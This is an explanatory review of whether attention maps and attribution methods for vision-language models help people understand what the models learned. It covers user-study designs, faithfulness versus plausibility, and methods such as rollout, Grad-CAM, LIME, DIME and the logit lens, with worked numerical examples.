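# Do visual explanations of attention in multimodal models help people understand what the models have learned?

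## What the question means and how help is measured

A vision-language model is a computer program that takes images and text together and produces an answer, a caption or a score for how well the two match. It computes its output through many steps of arithmetic using numbers set during training, so neither its users nor its developers can see directly why it gave a particular answer. Researchers have therefore tried to explain these models with pictures, such as a photograph with some regions brightened, a sentence with some words shaded, or a line joining a word to a region. An attention map shows attention weights, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much one input element contributes when the model updates another. An attribution map, also called a saliency map, shows an estimate of how much each input element affected the output.

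Whether these pictures help people understand a model depends on what "understand" means, and studies have used the word in quite different ways.

### One question, from image to answer

Many of the studies use visual question answering (VQA), a task in which a model answers a written question about an image. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) proposed an open-ended version with about 250,000 images and 760,000 questions, such as what kind of cheese is on a pizza or whether a man is crying. Because people disagree about answers, the team collected ten human answers to each question and scored a model's answer by how many of them it matched. An answer gets full marks for three or more matches, and a third of a mark per match below that.

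Yang, He and colleagues (2015), in *Stacked Attention Networks for Image Question Answering*, give the example of a photograph of a street with bicycles, one of which has dogs in its basket. The question is "what are sitting in the basket on a bicycle". Their model resizes the photograph to 448 by 448 pixels and treats it as a 14-by-14 grid of 196 regions. An image-recognition network turns each region into a list of 512 numbers that encode what is visible there, and another network turns the question into a list of numbers. The model uses both to compute a score for every region, then rescales the scores into attention weights, which are all positive and add up to 1.

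The model next mixes the regions in proportion to their weights, so a region with a weight of 0.6 supplies 60% of the mixture and one with a weight of 0.001 supplies almost nothing. The model adds the mixture to the numbers for the question and repeats the process with new weights. At the end it computes a probability for every answer on a fixed list (1,000 answers for the VQA dataset) and returns the most probable one, here "dogs". When the weights are laid over the photograph, the first set covers the bicycle, the basket and the dogs, and the second falls mostly on the dogs. This looks very much like a person searching the scene, which is much of the appeal of such maps and also a reason for caution.

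Later models work with tokens. A text token is a word or part of a word, which the model represents as a list of numbers. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the same kind of model to images by cutting each image into square patches, typically 16 by 16 pixels, and using the patches as tokens. At that size, an image 224 pixels square yields 196 patches.

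A feature is a quantity inside the model, such as the activation of one neuron, that responds to some pattern in the input. Nobody labels features during training. A neuron may respond to dogs, fur, questions that begin with "what colour", or some mixture that has no name.

### What a picture might explain

Most of these pictures are meant to show which inputs mattered for one answer. In the bicycle example, those inputs would be the region with the dogs and perhaps the word "basket".

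A picture can also be used to try to show how a word and a region acted together, which is harder. Suppose the score for the answer "red" rises by 2 points whenever the question contains the word "colour" and by 3 points whenever the image contains something red. Both inputs matter, but they do not interact, because their effects are simply added. Now suppose a red region raises the score only when the question asks about the object in that region. This effect cannot be split into one part for the word and another for the region. *MultiViz* (Liang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022), which presents a toolkit for visualising multimodal models, defines a cross-modal interaction as a case where the output cannot be written as a function of the word plus a function of the region. A large attention weight between a word and a region shows that information passed from one to the other at some point in the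 model, but it does not establish that they interacted, because later steps may not have used that information.

Understanding what an internal feature responds to means looking at many inputs together. Liang and colleagues show viewers the examples from a dataset that activate a feature most strongly, with highlights on each. For one feature, the examples are photographs of people holding sports equipment outdoors. The highlights are on the equipment, which suggests that the feature responds to sports equipment. Highlights on the ground would have suggested something like "outdoor ground".

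The difference matters because a model learns tendencies, while a map covers only one answer. *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) describes a 2016 VQA model that, when asked for the colour of a small object such as a soda can, may just name the dominant colour of the scene, even if there is no can. A viewer can't see that tendency in a single map and has to infer it from a series of cases.

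### What counts as help

Naming features correctly is the measure closest to the question of what a model has learned. A participant looks at visualisations of a feature and writes down what it responds to, for instance "questions about material". These answers are hard to mark because there is no list of true labels. Liang and colleagues instead used participants' confidence and their agreement with one another, but both can be high for a wrong label. A stricter test would be whether someone can use the label to predict which new inputs will activate the feature.

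Researchers can score prediction tests by comparing people's predictions with what the model does. In failure prediction, people say whether the model's answer will be right or wrong. In simulation, they name its exact answer. Chandrasekaran and colleagues used both tasks, and their set-up shows why scores need a baseline. Someone who always predicts that the model will be right scores 58% on their failure task with no insight into the model. Someone who knows only the model's most common answer to each question scores 31% on the simulation task.

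Appropriate reliance means following a model's advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. To measure it, researchers give people a decision to make, show them the model's advice, and record what they decide. How often people follow the advice is a poor measure of this. If a model is right 80% of the time, a person who always accepts its advice will also be right 80% of the time, but will have accepted all its mistakes. An explanation that makes people more likely to accept advice, whether it is right or wrong, could therefore raise their average score without making them any better at telling good advice from bad.

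Researchers also use ratings to measure whether people feel they understand a model. In *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (Alipour, Schulze and colleagues, 2020), participants rated how helpful each explanation was before they predicted whether the model would succeed, and afterwards rated how much they had relied on the explanations. Such ratings are useful, if only because people tend to abandon tools that confuse them. But they measure impressions, and people's ratings of how much they relied on an explanation do not show whether they were right to rely on it.

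A viewer can rate an explanation highly and still misunderstand the model. In an invented example, a VQA model has learned to answer "What colour is the umbrella?" with whatever colour covers most of the photograph. Its developers add a display that brightens the object named in the question. A viewer, Ana, looks at ten photographs in which an umbrella fills most of the frame. Each time, the umbrella lights up and the answer is right. She concludes that the model finds the umbrella and reads off its colour, and she gives the display five out of five.

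The next photograph shows a small green umbrella against a red brick wall. The display highlights the umbrella, as before. Ana predicts that the model will correctly answer "green", but it answers "red". When the developers ask her to name a feature, she calls it "red umbrellas", but it tracks the amount of red in the whole image. When a photograph is too dark for her to judge, she accepts the model's answer because of the display, which would have looked the same whatever the answer was.

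### Faithfulness and plausibility

Ana's display is plausible but unfaithful, because the brightened umbrella is an excellent reason to say "green" but the model did not use it. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion paper about language-processing models, uses "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation is to people and "faithfulness" for how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as being convincing about the model's prediction, whether that prediction is right or wrong. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) applies the distinction to vision-language tasks and cites a warning against confusing a faithful explanation with a good argument for the correct answer.

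An unfaithful explanation can still help people. Jacovi and Goldberg give a hypothetical example in which a text model comes with a heat map that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. The map doesn't show how the model decides, but users find the highlighted words more convincing than the highlighted punctuation, so they trust the right answers more often and do better at their task.

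Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that neither people's judgements of an explanation nor their performance with it can measure faithfulness. This seems plainly right for ratings. It is more debatable for simulation tasks, because the correct answer there is the model's own output, and they list simulation among the ways researchers turn an explanation into a checkable claim about the model. Still, a good simulation score could come from a cue like the commas. So a user study can show that people do better with a picture, but only a separate, computational test can show that the picture is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing, because any explanation simplifies and a determined critic will always find a case where it fails. They would rather know how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input.

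### How the studies are built

To find out whether explanations help, researchers need to know how well people perform without them. Participants who see no explanations form the control group. In a between-subjects design, each person works under one condition and researchers compare the groups. In a within-subjects design, each person works under several conditions and researchers compare that person's scores across them.

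Alipour and colleagues compared participants both across groups and with themselves. They divided 90 participants into six groups of 15. The control group never saw an explanation. Each of the other five groups had its own kind or combination of explanations, and alternated between blocks of five trials with them and blocks without. Comparing people with themselves removes differences in ability, which can hide a small effect in groups of 15. But someone who learns how the model behaves in one block carries that knowledge into the next. To avoid this, Chandrasekaran and colleagues let each of their 280 participants take part only once.

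Any result would have been somewhat different with other participants. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated studies. If explanations raised accuracy by 3 percentage points in a study, with an interval from −3 to +9, the study would neither show a benefit nor rule out a sizeable one. "No significant difference" in a small study often means only this. The number of people matters as well as the number of judgements. In the simulation experiment by Liang and colleagues, three people each judged 20 examples per setting, so the 60 judgements in each setting came from only three people.

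Researchers preregister a study by filing their hypotheses, sample size and planned analysis in a dated public record before they collect data. This guards against picking out whichever comparison happened to look good. A study that compares five kinds of explanation with a control group on three outcomes makes 15 comparisons. If no explanation had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one would look significant at the usual 5% threshold would be 54%.

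Krippendorff's alpha measures how far raters agree beyond chance. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. If raters differ on 20% of pairs of labels and would differ on 50% by chance, alpha is 1 − 0.2/0.5, or 0.6. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and systematic disagreement gives a negative value. A common rule of thumb is to rely on the labels only if alpha is at least 0.8. Even labels with a high alpha can be wrong, because raters can all make the same mistake, as five people in Ana's position might if they all wrote "red umbrellas".

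### The models that the studies tested

The early VQA networks resemble the one in the bicycle example, with an image network, a question network and very little attention in between. Alipour and colleagues used a 2017 design with a single attention layer and 3,000 possible answers. The 2016 model that Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested was more elaborate and applied attention to both the image and the question, at the level of words, phrases and the whole question. In the simplest of these networks, all the information from the image passes through one set of attention weights, so an attention map covers the only route from image to answer. The map doesn't show what the question contributes by itself. For example, if a model tends to answer "white" to any question about a colour, its answer may depend very little on the image.

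Transformers stack many attention layers, each of which works on the output of the one below. *LXMERT* (Tan and Bansal, 2019) introduced a transformer of the same name that several later studies examined. A separate detector picks out 36 objects in the photograph, and the model processes these alongside the words instead of using a grid. Nine layers relate words to words, five relate objects to objects, and five more use cross-modal attention, in which words and objects draw on each other. Since cross-modal attention runs in both directions, one question produces ten sets of cross-modal weights, or more counting the parallel sets, called heads, inside each layer, so there is no longer a single attention map to show. In the upper layers, the element that stands for a dog also carries information from the words and other objects, so a high weight on it need not mean that the dog's pixels were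 what mattered.

Most current multimodal language models share a design that *LRCP* (2026) and *Towards Efficient Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describe. A vision encoder turns patches of the image into numerical representations, a projector converts these into visual tokens, and a large language model processes visual and text tokens as a single sequence and writes its answer one token at a time. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives figures for Gemma 3, an openly available model from Google. An image of 896 by 896 pixels becomes 4,096 patches, which are averaged into 256 visual tokens, so each token represents a square of 56 by 56 pixels. The version with 4 billion parameters has 34 layers, so an answer of 20 tokens involves 680 sets of attention weights, not counting the separate heads within each layer. Anyone who wants a single picture has to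 select from these sets or combine them.

Most of the user studies date from 2016 to 2022 and tested early networks or transformers from LXMERT's time. Models' answers have changed form since then too. Naming a model's exact answer is a well-defined task when the model chooses from a list of 1,000, but much less so when it writes a paragraph.

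## How the visual explanations are computed

A highlighted region in a photograph can represent an attention weight, a gradient, or the drop in a score when that region is covered. All three look similar, so a viewer who doesn't know which one is shown can easily misread the picture.

### Raw attention

In a transformer, each attention layer computes three lists of numbers for every token, called a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the layer compares that token's query with the keys of the tokens it can draw on. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, give the standard formula:

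A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d), O = AV

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of each query. The softmax function rescales the scores into attention weights. For example, it turns scores of 2.0, 0.75 and 0.05 for three image regions into weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The output O is the weighted mixture of values.

A raw attention map shows only the attention weights, A, and leaves out the values. Suppose that, per unit of weight, the first region adds 0.1 to the score of the answer, the second 2.0 and the third 0.5. Their contributions are then 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, 0.2 × 2.0 = 0.40 and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The second region supplies about 77% of the total, yet the map shows it far dimmer than the first. Chefer and colleagues make the same objection in general terms, noting that an attention head combines queries, keys and values, but the weights reflect only the queries and keys.

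Anyone who makes such a map also has to choose which layer and heads to use. A common choice is the last layer, averaged over its heads. But heads differ in importance, and Chefer and colleagues warn that a plain average distorts the result. Using a single head instead raises the question of how to choose it. In *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026) compared models' attention with human gaze. One of their models, Molmo 7B-D, has 28 layers of 28 heads, so there were 784 candidate maps for every image. They chose the head whose maps best matched people's gaze on one set of images and scored it on others. This method suits their comparison, but a developer who used it to explain a model would be showing users a map chosen for its resemblance to human gaze.

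Christian and colleagues also averaged each head's weights over all the words of the generated caption, which loses the link between words and regions. If the map for "dog" covers the dog and the map for "basket" covers the basket, their average covers both. Molmo's maps had a resolution of 28 by 28 cells, while those of Qwen3.5 9B, another openly available model, had only 8 by 8. The team interpolated both to 256 by 256 pixels, so each Qwen3.5 cell covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels, and any fine shading inside it comes from the interpolation.

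Attention rollout combines the attention weights from all layers instead of choosing one layer. Suppose the token used for the answer gives the basket a weight of 0.5 in an upper layer, and the basket gives the dog a weight of 0.4 in the layer below. The route from the dog through the basket to the answer then counts for 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Rollout adds up all such routes by multiplying the layers' weight matrices. It first adds an identity matrix to each, because a transformer layer adds its output to its input, so every token keeps its own information. Since attention weights are never negative, rollout cannot distinguish evidence for an answer from evidence against it. Chefer and colleagues note that contributions that should cancel instead accumulate across layers.

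### Gradient-weighted maps

A gradient is the rate at which one number changes when another changes slightly. To make a map using gradients, researchers pick an answer, such as "dogs", and compute how small changes inside the model would affect that answer's score. The same photograph and question can therefore yield different maps for "dogs" and "cats", even though the attention weights stay the same.

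Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, dates from 2017. Its original use was with convolutional image networks, whose later layers hold a stack of grids, each of which responds to some visual pattern. For every grid Fₖ, Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the answer's score over all the cells to get one weight αₖ. It then adds up the weighted grids and sets negative totals to zero:

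map = max(0, Σₖ αₖFₖ)

A grid that responds to fur will get a large weight for "dogs" and perhaps none for "bicycle". The main choice is which layer to use. Late layers respond to whole objects, but their grids have few cells, so the map is coarse. To apply the method to transformers, Chefer and colleagues treated the heads of the last attention layer as the stack of grids.

Their own method combines gradients with attention in every layer and was, as far as they knew, the first to cover models with cross-modal attention. It begins with a corrected attention matrix for each layer:

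Ā = average over heads of max(0, ∇A ⊙ A)

Here ∇A is the gradient of the answer's score with respect to the attention weights, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. In the example of the three regions, the gradients are 0.1, 2.0 and 0.5, so the products are 0.07, 0.40 and 0.05, and the second region correctly ranks first. In a deep network, the products only approximate each region's contribution, because a gradient describes the effect of small changes and a region's whole contribution may be a large one.

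The method then follows information through the layers with four tables. Table W records how relevant each word is to each other word, P does this for pairs of regions, C holds the relevance of regions to words, and D the relevance of words to regions. Before the first layer, no token has drawn on any other, so W and P start as identity matrices and C and D as zeros. When a layer mixes words with words, the updates are:

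W ← W + ĀW, C ← C + ĀC

The rule for C is there because a word may already have absorbed something from the image, which it now passes on to other words. When words draw on regions, the updates become:

C ← C + W̄ᵀĀP̄, W ← W + ĀD

The bars on W and P indicate that the matrices have been rescaled. The method subtracts the identity matrix, rescales each row of the result to sum to 1, and adds the identity matrix back. This gives equal weight to a token's own content and the content it absorbed. The rules for regions are the same, with tokens and regions swapped.

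An invented example shows the effect of P̄. The basket region has a corrected weight of 0.3 on the dog region and 0.1 on itself. Rescaling turns these into 0.75 and 0.25, and adding the identity gives the basket's row in P̄ values of 0.75 for the dog and 1.25 for the basket. The dog drew only on itself, so its row has a 2 for the dog. The token used for the answer draws on the basket with a corrected weight of 0.4 and on the dog with 0.2. The basket's relevance is therefore 0.4 × 1.25 = 0.5, and the dog's is 0.2 × 2 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.7. A map of the last step alone would make the basket twice as bright as the dog, but the propagated map makes the dog brighter because much of what the basket passed on came from the dog.

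For a model like LXMERT, the method draws the final picture from the rows for the classification token, an extra token from which the model computes its answer. The row in W determines the shading of the question, and the row in C determines the shading of the image. Models that process words and regions as one sequence need only one large table and the first rule. The formula for Ā removes negative products, so a region that counted against "dogs" can look just as dark as one that had no effect.

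### Altering the input

Other methods change the input and record how the output changes, without using the model's internal numbers. The best known is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). According to *DIME* (Lyu, Liang and colleagues, 2022), LIME divides the input into parts, such as words or image patches, and makes many copies with random parts altered. It runs the model on every copy, records the score of one answer, and fits a linear formula that predicts this score from which parts were left intact. Each part's coefficient is its importance. The usual display colours regions with large positive coefficients green and those with large negative ones red. When there are two kinds of input, LIME alters one and holds the other fixed.

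An extension of the earlier example about the answer "red" shows what this does to joint effects. There, the word "colour" in the question added 2 points and a red region in the image added 3. Suppose that the two together add another 4. With x = 1 if the word is present, y = 1 if the region is present, and 0 otherwise, the score is

f = 2x + 3y + 4xy

and equals 9 when both are there. With the image held fixed, deleting the word lowers the score from 9 to 3, so LIME gives the word an importance of 6. With the question held fixed, covering the region lowers the score from 9 to 2, and the region gets 7. The two add up to 13, more than the whole score, because each includes the joint effect in full.

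Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid the double counting. Imagine adding the inputs one at a time, and record how much the score rises when each arrives. An input's Shapley value is its average rise over all possible orders:

φᵢ = average over orders of [v(inputs before i, and i) − v(inputs before i)]

where v is the model's score when only the listed inputs are visible. The word adds 2 if it comes first and 6 if it comes second, so its value is 4. The region adds 3 or 7, so its value is 5. These do add up to 9, but only because the method splits the joint effect evenly, and a viewer who sees 4 and 5 can't tell that there was any interaction.

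With n inputs there are 2ⁿ combinations to try, so in practice programs test only a sample of them, and two runs can produce slightly different maps. Someone also has to choose how to remove a region. It can be painted black, blurred or replaced with an average colour, but the model may respond to a black square itself. If a method covers much of the picture at once, the image may become unrecognisable, and the model's behaviour on such images is weak evidence of how it behaves on ordinary ones.

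Lyu and colleagues designed DIME to separate single-modality effects from joint effects before drawing any map. For a model M with a question x₁ and an image x₂, the single-modality part is

U = E₁[M] + E₂[M] − E₁₂[M]

and the joint part is M − U. E₁ means the average over many questions with the image held fixed, E₂ the average over many images with the question held fixed, and E₁₂ the average over both. To estimate them, DIME takes N examples from a dataset and runs the model on every question paired with every image, N² runs in all. It then applies LIME to each part, which yields four pictures: one for the image alone, one for the question alone, and one for each side of the joint effect.

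In the DIME paper's example, LXMERT answers "glass" when asked what a table is made of. Ordinary LIME highlights parts of the table and a glass bottle. DIME's explanation for the image alone highlights the bottle, a wine glass and the table, any of which could lead a model to answer "glass" without using the question. Its explanation for the joint effect of the image and the question highlights only the table.

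DIME's numbers depend on its use of averages. If the word "colour" and the red region in the example above each occur in half the data, independently of each other, U is 8 and the joint part is 1. The joint part is 1 rather than 4 because DIME compares the input with a typical one, while the coefficient in the formula's 4xy term comes from a comparison with an empty one. Both comparisons are legitimate, but different tools' measures of interaction can't be compared without checking their baselines.

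If LIME uses 1,000 altered copies and N is 100, calculating one DIME explanation directly takes 10 million runs of the model. Lyu and colleagues reduce this to 100,000 runs per explanation on one side of the input by storing the 10,000 original results and recomputing only the row or column that an alteration affects. DIME also needs a continuous score for each answer. When they tried it on a model that returned one discrete answer, it often produced nothing meaningful, because small alterations didn't change the answer.

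DIME builds on an earlier method, EMAP, from Hessel and Lee's *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?* (2020). EMAP removes the part of a model's predictions that depends on interactions between modalities, across a whole dataset, and compares the results with the original predictions. In tests on seven multimodal classification tasks, this removal left the most likely label unchanged in more than 95% of cases on average for every dataset but one. A map can therefore show a real interaction that did not determine the model's answer.

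### Interactions between words and regions

Drawing a line from a word to an image region requires a number that measures the interaction between the two. MultiViz, by Liang and colleagues, computes it by taking a gradient twice, first with respect to one input and then the other. For example, if f = 2x + 3y + 4xy, the gradient with respect to x is 2 + 4y, and the gradient of that with respect to y is 4. The terms 2x and 3y drop out, leaving only the coefficient of the interaction term, 4xy.

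One can also find it without gradients by switching the inputs on and off:

f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0) = 9 − 2 − 3 + 0 = 4

A multimodal model represents each word as a list of numbers. When a user picks a word, such as "birds", MultiViz computes the gradient of the model's output with respect to each number in that word's list and adds these gradients together. It then takes the gradient of that sum with respect to every pixel or detected object, and highlights the places where the result is largest in absolute value. In one example, it highlights all the birds in a photograph.

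This method can go wrong in several ways. Positive and negative gradients can cancel when the program adds them. A highlight based on size alone doesn't show whether the pair raised or lowered the score. Liang and colleagues argue that every interaction produces a nonzero second-order gradient somewhere, but this assumes a smooth function. For example, f = max(0, x + y − 1) is 1 when both inputs are on and 0 otherwise. The on/off calculation gives an interaction of 1, but the second-order gradient is zero everywhere except along the kink at x + y = 1, where it is undefined. Many networks contain steps with similar kinks. Attention layers also contain smooth steps, so the gradient won't vanish altogether, but it may miss part of an interaction.

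*Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (Moeller, Tilli and colleagues, 2024) shows how the two calculations are connected. The paper studies CLIP, a widely used model with separate encoders for images and text that scores how well an image and a caption match. It starts from the on/off formula, with a black image and a row of meaningless padding tokens as the "off" inputs, and proves that this formula equals the second-order gradient added up over all the inputs between "off" and "on". In the example, the gradient is 4 throughout, so the sum is also 4. Adding up gradients along the way also handles a kink better than measuring the gradient at a single point.

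CLIP's encoders don't exchange information until the final comparison, so the method can handle each one separately. For each encoder, it moves in small steps from the "off" input to the real one and averages the gradients. Multiplying the two results gives a number for every pair of word and patch. A 10-token caption and a 14-by-14 grid yield 1,960 numbers, too many for one picture, so the user selects a phrase and the program adds up its values for each patch. If the user selects a box in the image instead, the program shades the caption. Red marks pairs that raise the match score and blue marks those that lower it, so a map can also show mismatches. The derivation requires separate encoders, so it doesn't carry over to models like LXMERT, in which words and regions mix at many layers.

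Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, obtain numbers for pairs by hiding tokens. Their method, FIxLIP, treats the match score as the result of a game in which patches and text tokens are the players. It hides many random sets of tokens, records the score v(M) for each set M that stays visible, and finds the numbers e that make the following formula fit best:

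v(M) ≈ e₀ + Σ eᵢ + Σ eᵢⱼ

The first sum runs over the visible tokens and the second over the visible pairs. In the "red" example, FIxLIP would return 2 for the word, 3 for the region and 4 for the pair.

The main setting is p, the probability that any one token stays visible. At p = 0.5, all combinations count equally. A higher p favours inputs that are mostly intact, and Baniecki and colleagues recommend it to address the problem of unrecognisable images. They can turn the result into an ordinary heat map by giving each token its own number plus p times the sum of its interactions. With p = 0.5, the word gets 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4 and the region gets 5, the same as their Shapley values. With p = 0.7, they get 4.8 and 5.8, which no longer add up to the score of 9. These are weighted Banzhaf values, which are related to Shapley values but allow control over how much of the input to hide, without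 guaranteeing that the values add up to the score.

An image of 196 patches and a text of 30 tokens form 25,425 pairs. To reduce computation, Baniecki and colleagues either keep the 72 tokens that matter most individually, which leaves 2,556 pairs, or consider only the 5,880 pairs of one patch and one text token. They also save time by altering images and texts separately. They get 10,000 scores from 100 altered images and 100 altered texts, because CLIP can compare any stored image with any stored text. They report that their approach is 5 to 20 times more efficient than the usual Shapley-based one. *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (2026) applies the same game to a version of CLIP for biomedical images.

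### Models that write an answer token by token

A model that writes "a plate with a fork" makes a separate prediction for each token, so each token can have its own map. Each prediction also depends on the text so far, a complication that didn't arise with the older methods.

A simple approach, the logit lens, makes use of the model's last step. To choose the next token, the model multiplies its current state by a table that has one column of weights for each token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same column to the image. As *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (2025) sets it out, the brightness of patch i for a given token is

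aᵢ = zᵢ · w

where zᵢ is the state of that patch at some layer and w is the column for the token. Patches whose states point towards "fork" light up. The user has to choose the layer, but the calculation needs neither gradients nor extra runs.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, found that such maps carry over highlights from earlier words. When Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open model, wrote "fork" after "plate", the map for "fork" lit up the plate as well. Their method subtracts an estimate of this carry-over. The estimate E is an average of the maps for all the earlier tokens, in which those most related to the present one count most. Earlier copies of the same word are left out, since subtracting them would erase the very thing the map should show. The corrected map is

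max(0, A − sE)

where A is the original map and s is the multiplier that makes sE match A as closely as possible. Suppose that three patches show a plate, a fork and a tablecloth, that the map for "fork" reads 6, 5 and 1, and that E reads 8, 1 and 1. The best multiplier is about 0.82, and the corrected map reads 0, 4.2 and 0.2. A final filter removes isolated bright specks by ranking the values in each 3-by-3 window and averaging them with most weight on the middle ranks.

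On photographs with hand-drawn object outlines, the correction raised the overlap between the map for a word and the outline of its object from 21.2% to 27.4%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this measures plausibility, not faithfulness. The distinction matters here because the model may well have relied on the plate to produce the word "fork", in which case the subtraction removes something the model used.

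In most of these models, each token can draw only on earlier tokens, and the image usually comes before the question. The states of the patches are then the same whatever the user asks, so the uncorrected map for "fork" is too. The map is useful for seeing where the model's encoding of the image resembles "fork", but it doesn't show how the model arrived at the word in a particular answer.

*Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (2025) returns to altering the input. Its method, EAGLE, lets the user choose one or more tokens of the answer, then searches for the image regions that matter to those tokens. It scores regions on whether they are sufficient for the model to produce the tokens and whether removing them makes the tokens less likely. At each step, this greedy search adds the region that most improves the combined score, and the order of selection becomes the ranking in the map.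 EAGLE also estimates how much each token depends on the image and how much on the preceding words. In "a plate with a fork", the second "a" probably follows almost entirely from grammar. A plain greedy search through 50 regions would need 50 + 49 + … + 1 = 1,275 evaluations, so such maps take far more computation than a logit lens.

### Views of a single feature

The methods so far explain an output, but most work just as well on a feature. Liang and colleagues take the features from the layer just before the output. MultiViz finds which parts of one input activate a given feature by running its usual calculations on the feature's activation instead of the answer's score. The result is a heat map or a set of word-region links for that feature.

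The program ranks every example in a dataset by how strongly it activates the feature, then shows the top ones. The designer of the display chooses the dataset and the number of examples to show. If only the top five appear, a feature that responds strongly to tennis rackets and moderately to every kind of long handle will look like a racket feature. Adding some examples from the middle of the ranking and some that don't activate the feature would help expose such errors.

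MultiViz also estimates how features combine into an answer. It fits a linear formula that predicts outputs from features, with a penalty that pushes most coefficients to zero, and lists the features with the largest coefficients. The formula approximates the model's last step, and the penalty makes it somewhat less accurate but keeps the list short enough to read.

Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to get around the problem of neurons that respond to a mixture with no name, and Baniecki and colleagues mention them among the tools for studying CLIP's internals. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite a model's internal state h as a longer list z in which nearly all entries are zero, and then to rebuild the state from that list:

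z = max(0, Wh + b), ĥ = Vz + c

Training adjusts W, V, b and c to minimise ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises large or numerous active entries. A state of 768 numbers might become a list of 6,144, with a few dozen active for any one patch. Each entry of z is a feature. Researchers display it as they would a neuron, with the examples that activate it most and a map of its activation on each image.

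Researchers are free to choose the length of the list and the value of λ. A longer list may split "dog" into several breeds, and a larger λ gives cleaner features but a worse reconstruction. The features belong to the second network, so if the reconstruction is poor, some of what the original model uses will be missing from every picture.

### Which models expose their attention

Attention weights may be unavailable even to researchers who run an open model on their own machines and can, in principle, read out any number inside it. Li and colleagues point out that FlashAttention and SDPA, two common ways of computing attention quickly, don't return the weights. FlashAttention works through the tokens in blocks and never stores the full table of weights. Researchers can usually switch to a slower version that stores it, but for a sequence of 4,096 tokens, a model with 28 layers of 28 heads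 has about 13 billion attention weights. Rollout needs all of them, while a raw map for one answer token needs only a small part.

Outsiders can't inspect the internal numbers of a closed-source model such as OpenAI's GPT-4o. They can still alter the input and observe the output, but this gives methods like DIME very little information if the service returns only the answer text, which either changes or stays the same.

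| Method | What it needs from the model |
|---|---|
| Raw attention | Attention weights of the layers on display |
| Rollout | Attention weights of every layer |
| Relevance propagation | Attention weights of every layer, and gradients |
| Second-order gradients | Gradients, computed twice |
| Logit lens, Token Activation Map | States of the image tokens and the output weights |
| Sparse autoencoders | Internal states for a large set of inputs |
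| LIME, Shapley values, FIxLIP | A score for each altered input |
| DIME | A continuous score for each answer, over many runs |

Some newer models use full attention in only some of their layers. The other layers typically carry information forward in a running summary of fixed size, which takes less computation for long inputs but produces no softmax weight for each pair of tokens. Qwen3.5 9B is one of these hybrids, so Christian and colleagues could extract attention only from its 8 full-attention layers. With 16 heads per layer, that gave 128 maps, compared with 784 for Molmo.

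In such a model, a raw attention map shows only part of the image's influence on the answer. A region may look dark in all 128 maps and still have influenced the answer through the other layers. Rollout and the relevance rules of Chefer and colleagues have a more basic problem. They multiply attention matrices from one layer to the next, and the other layers have no such matrix. Using these methods would mean either skipping those layers, which ignores any mixing of information within them, or devising a substitute for the missing matrices. Methods that use gradients or altered inputs still work, since neither depends on how a layer passes information along.

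## Computational tests of what the maps show

A viewer who trusts a wrong map will learn something false about the model. Researchers can test a map without recruiting participants by changing the model or its input and comparing the result with what the map implies. Such tests can assess faithfulness but not plausibility, as *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) notes.

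### Deleting the highlighted inputs

If a map marks the parts of the input that mattered, removing them should change the output, and removing everything else should not. Agarwal (2025), in *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI*, calls these properties necessity and sufficiency. If f(x) is the model's score for its original answer, a map passes both tests when

|f(x) − f(x without the highlighted parts)| is large, and
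|f(x) − f(highlighted parts alone)| is small.

The two tests can disagree. Suppose a photograph shows two dogs, either of which is enough for the model to answer "dog". A map that highlights only the left one passes the sufficiency test but fails the necessity test, because the model can still answer "dog" from the right one. The map correctly identifies the left dog as evidence but omits the right one.

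Neither formula distinguishes elements that raise the model's confidence from those that lower it. In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) removed the element with the largest weight and recorded whether the model's confidence in its answer fell or rose. If the map gave the element a positive weight and confidence rose, they counted a violation. Their VQA models were two transformers, LXMERT and VisualBERT, and two attention networks from 2017 and 2018.

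On a standard VQA dataset, raw attention produced violations in 40% of cases, meaning that the brightest element lowered the model's confidence, which a raw map cannot show. Multiplying attention by its gradient cut the rate to 6%. Using only the gradient's sign gave 27% and using only its size gave 25%, so the drop to 6% required both. For the transformers, the relevance method of Chefer and colleagues did well.

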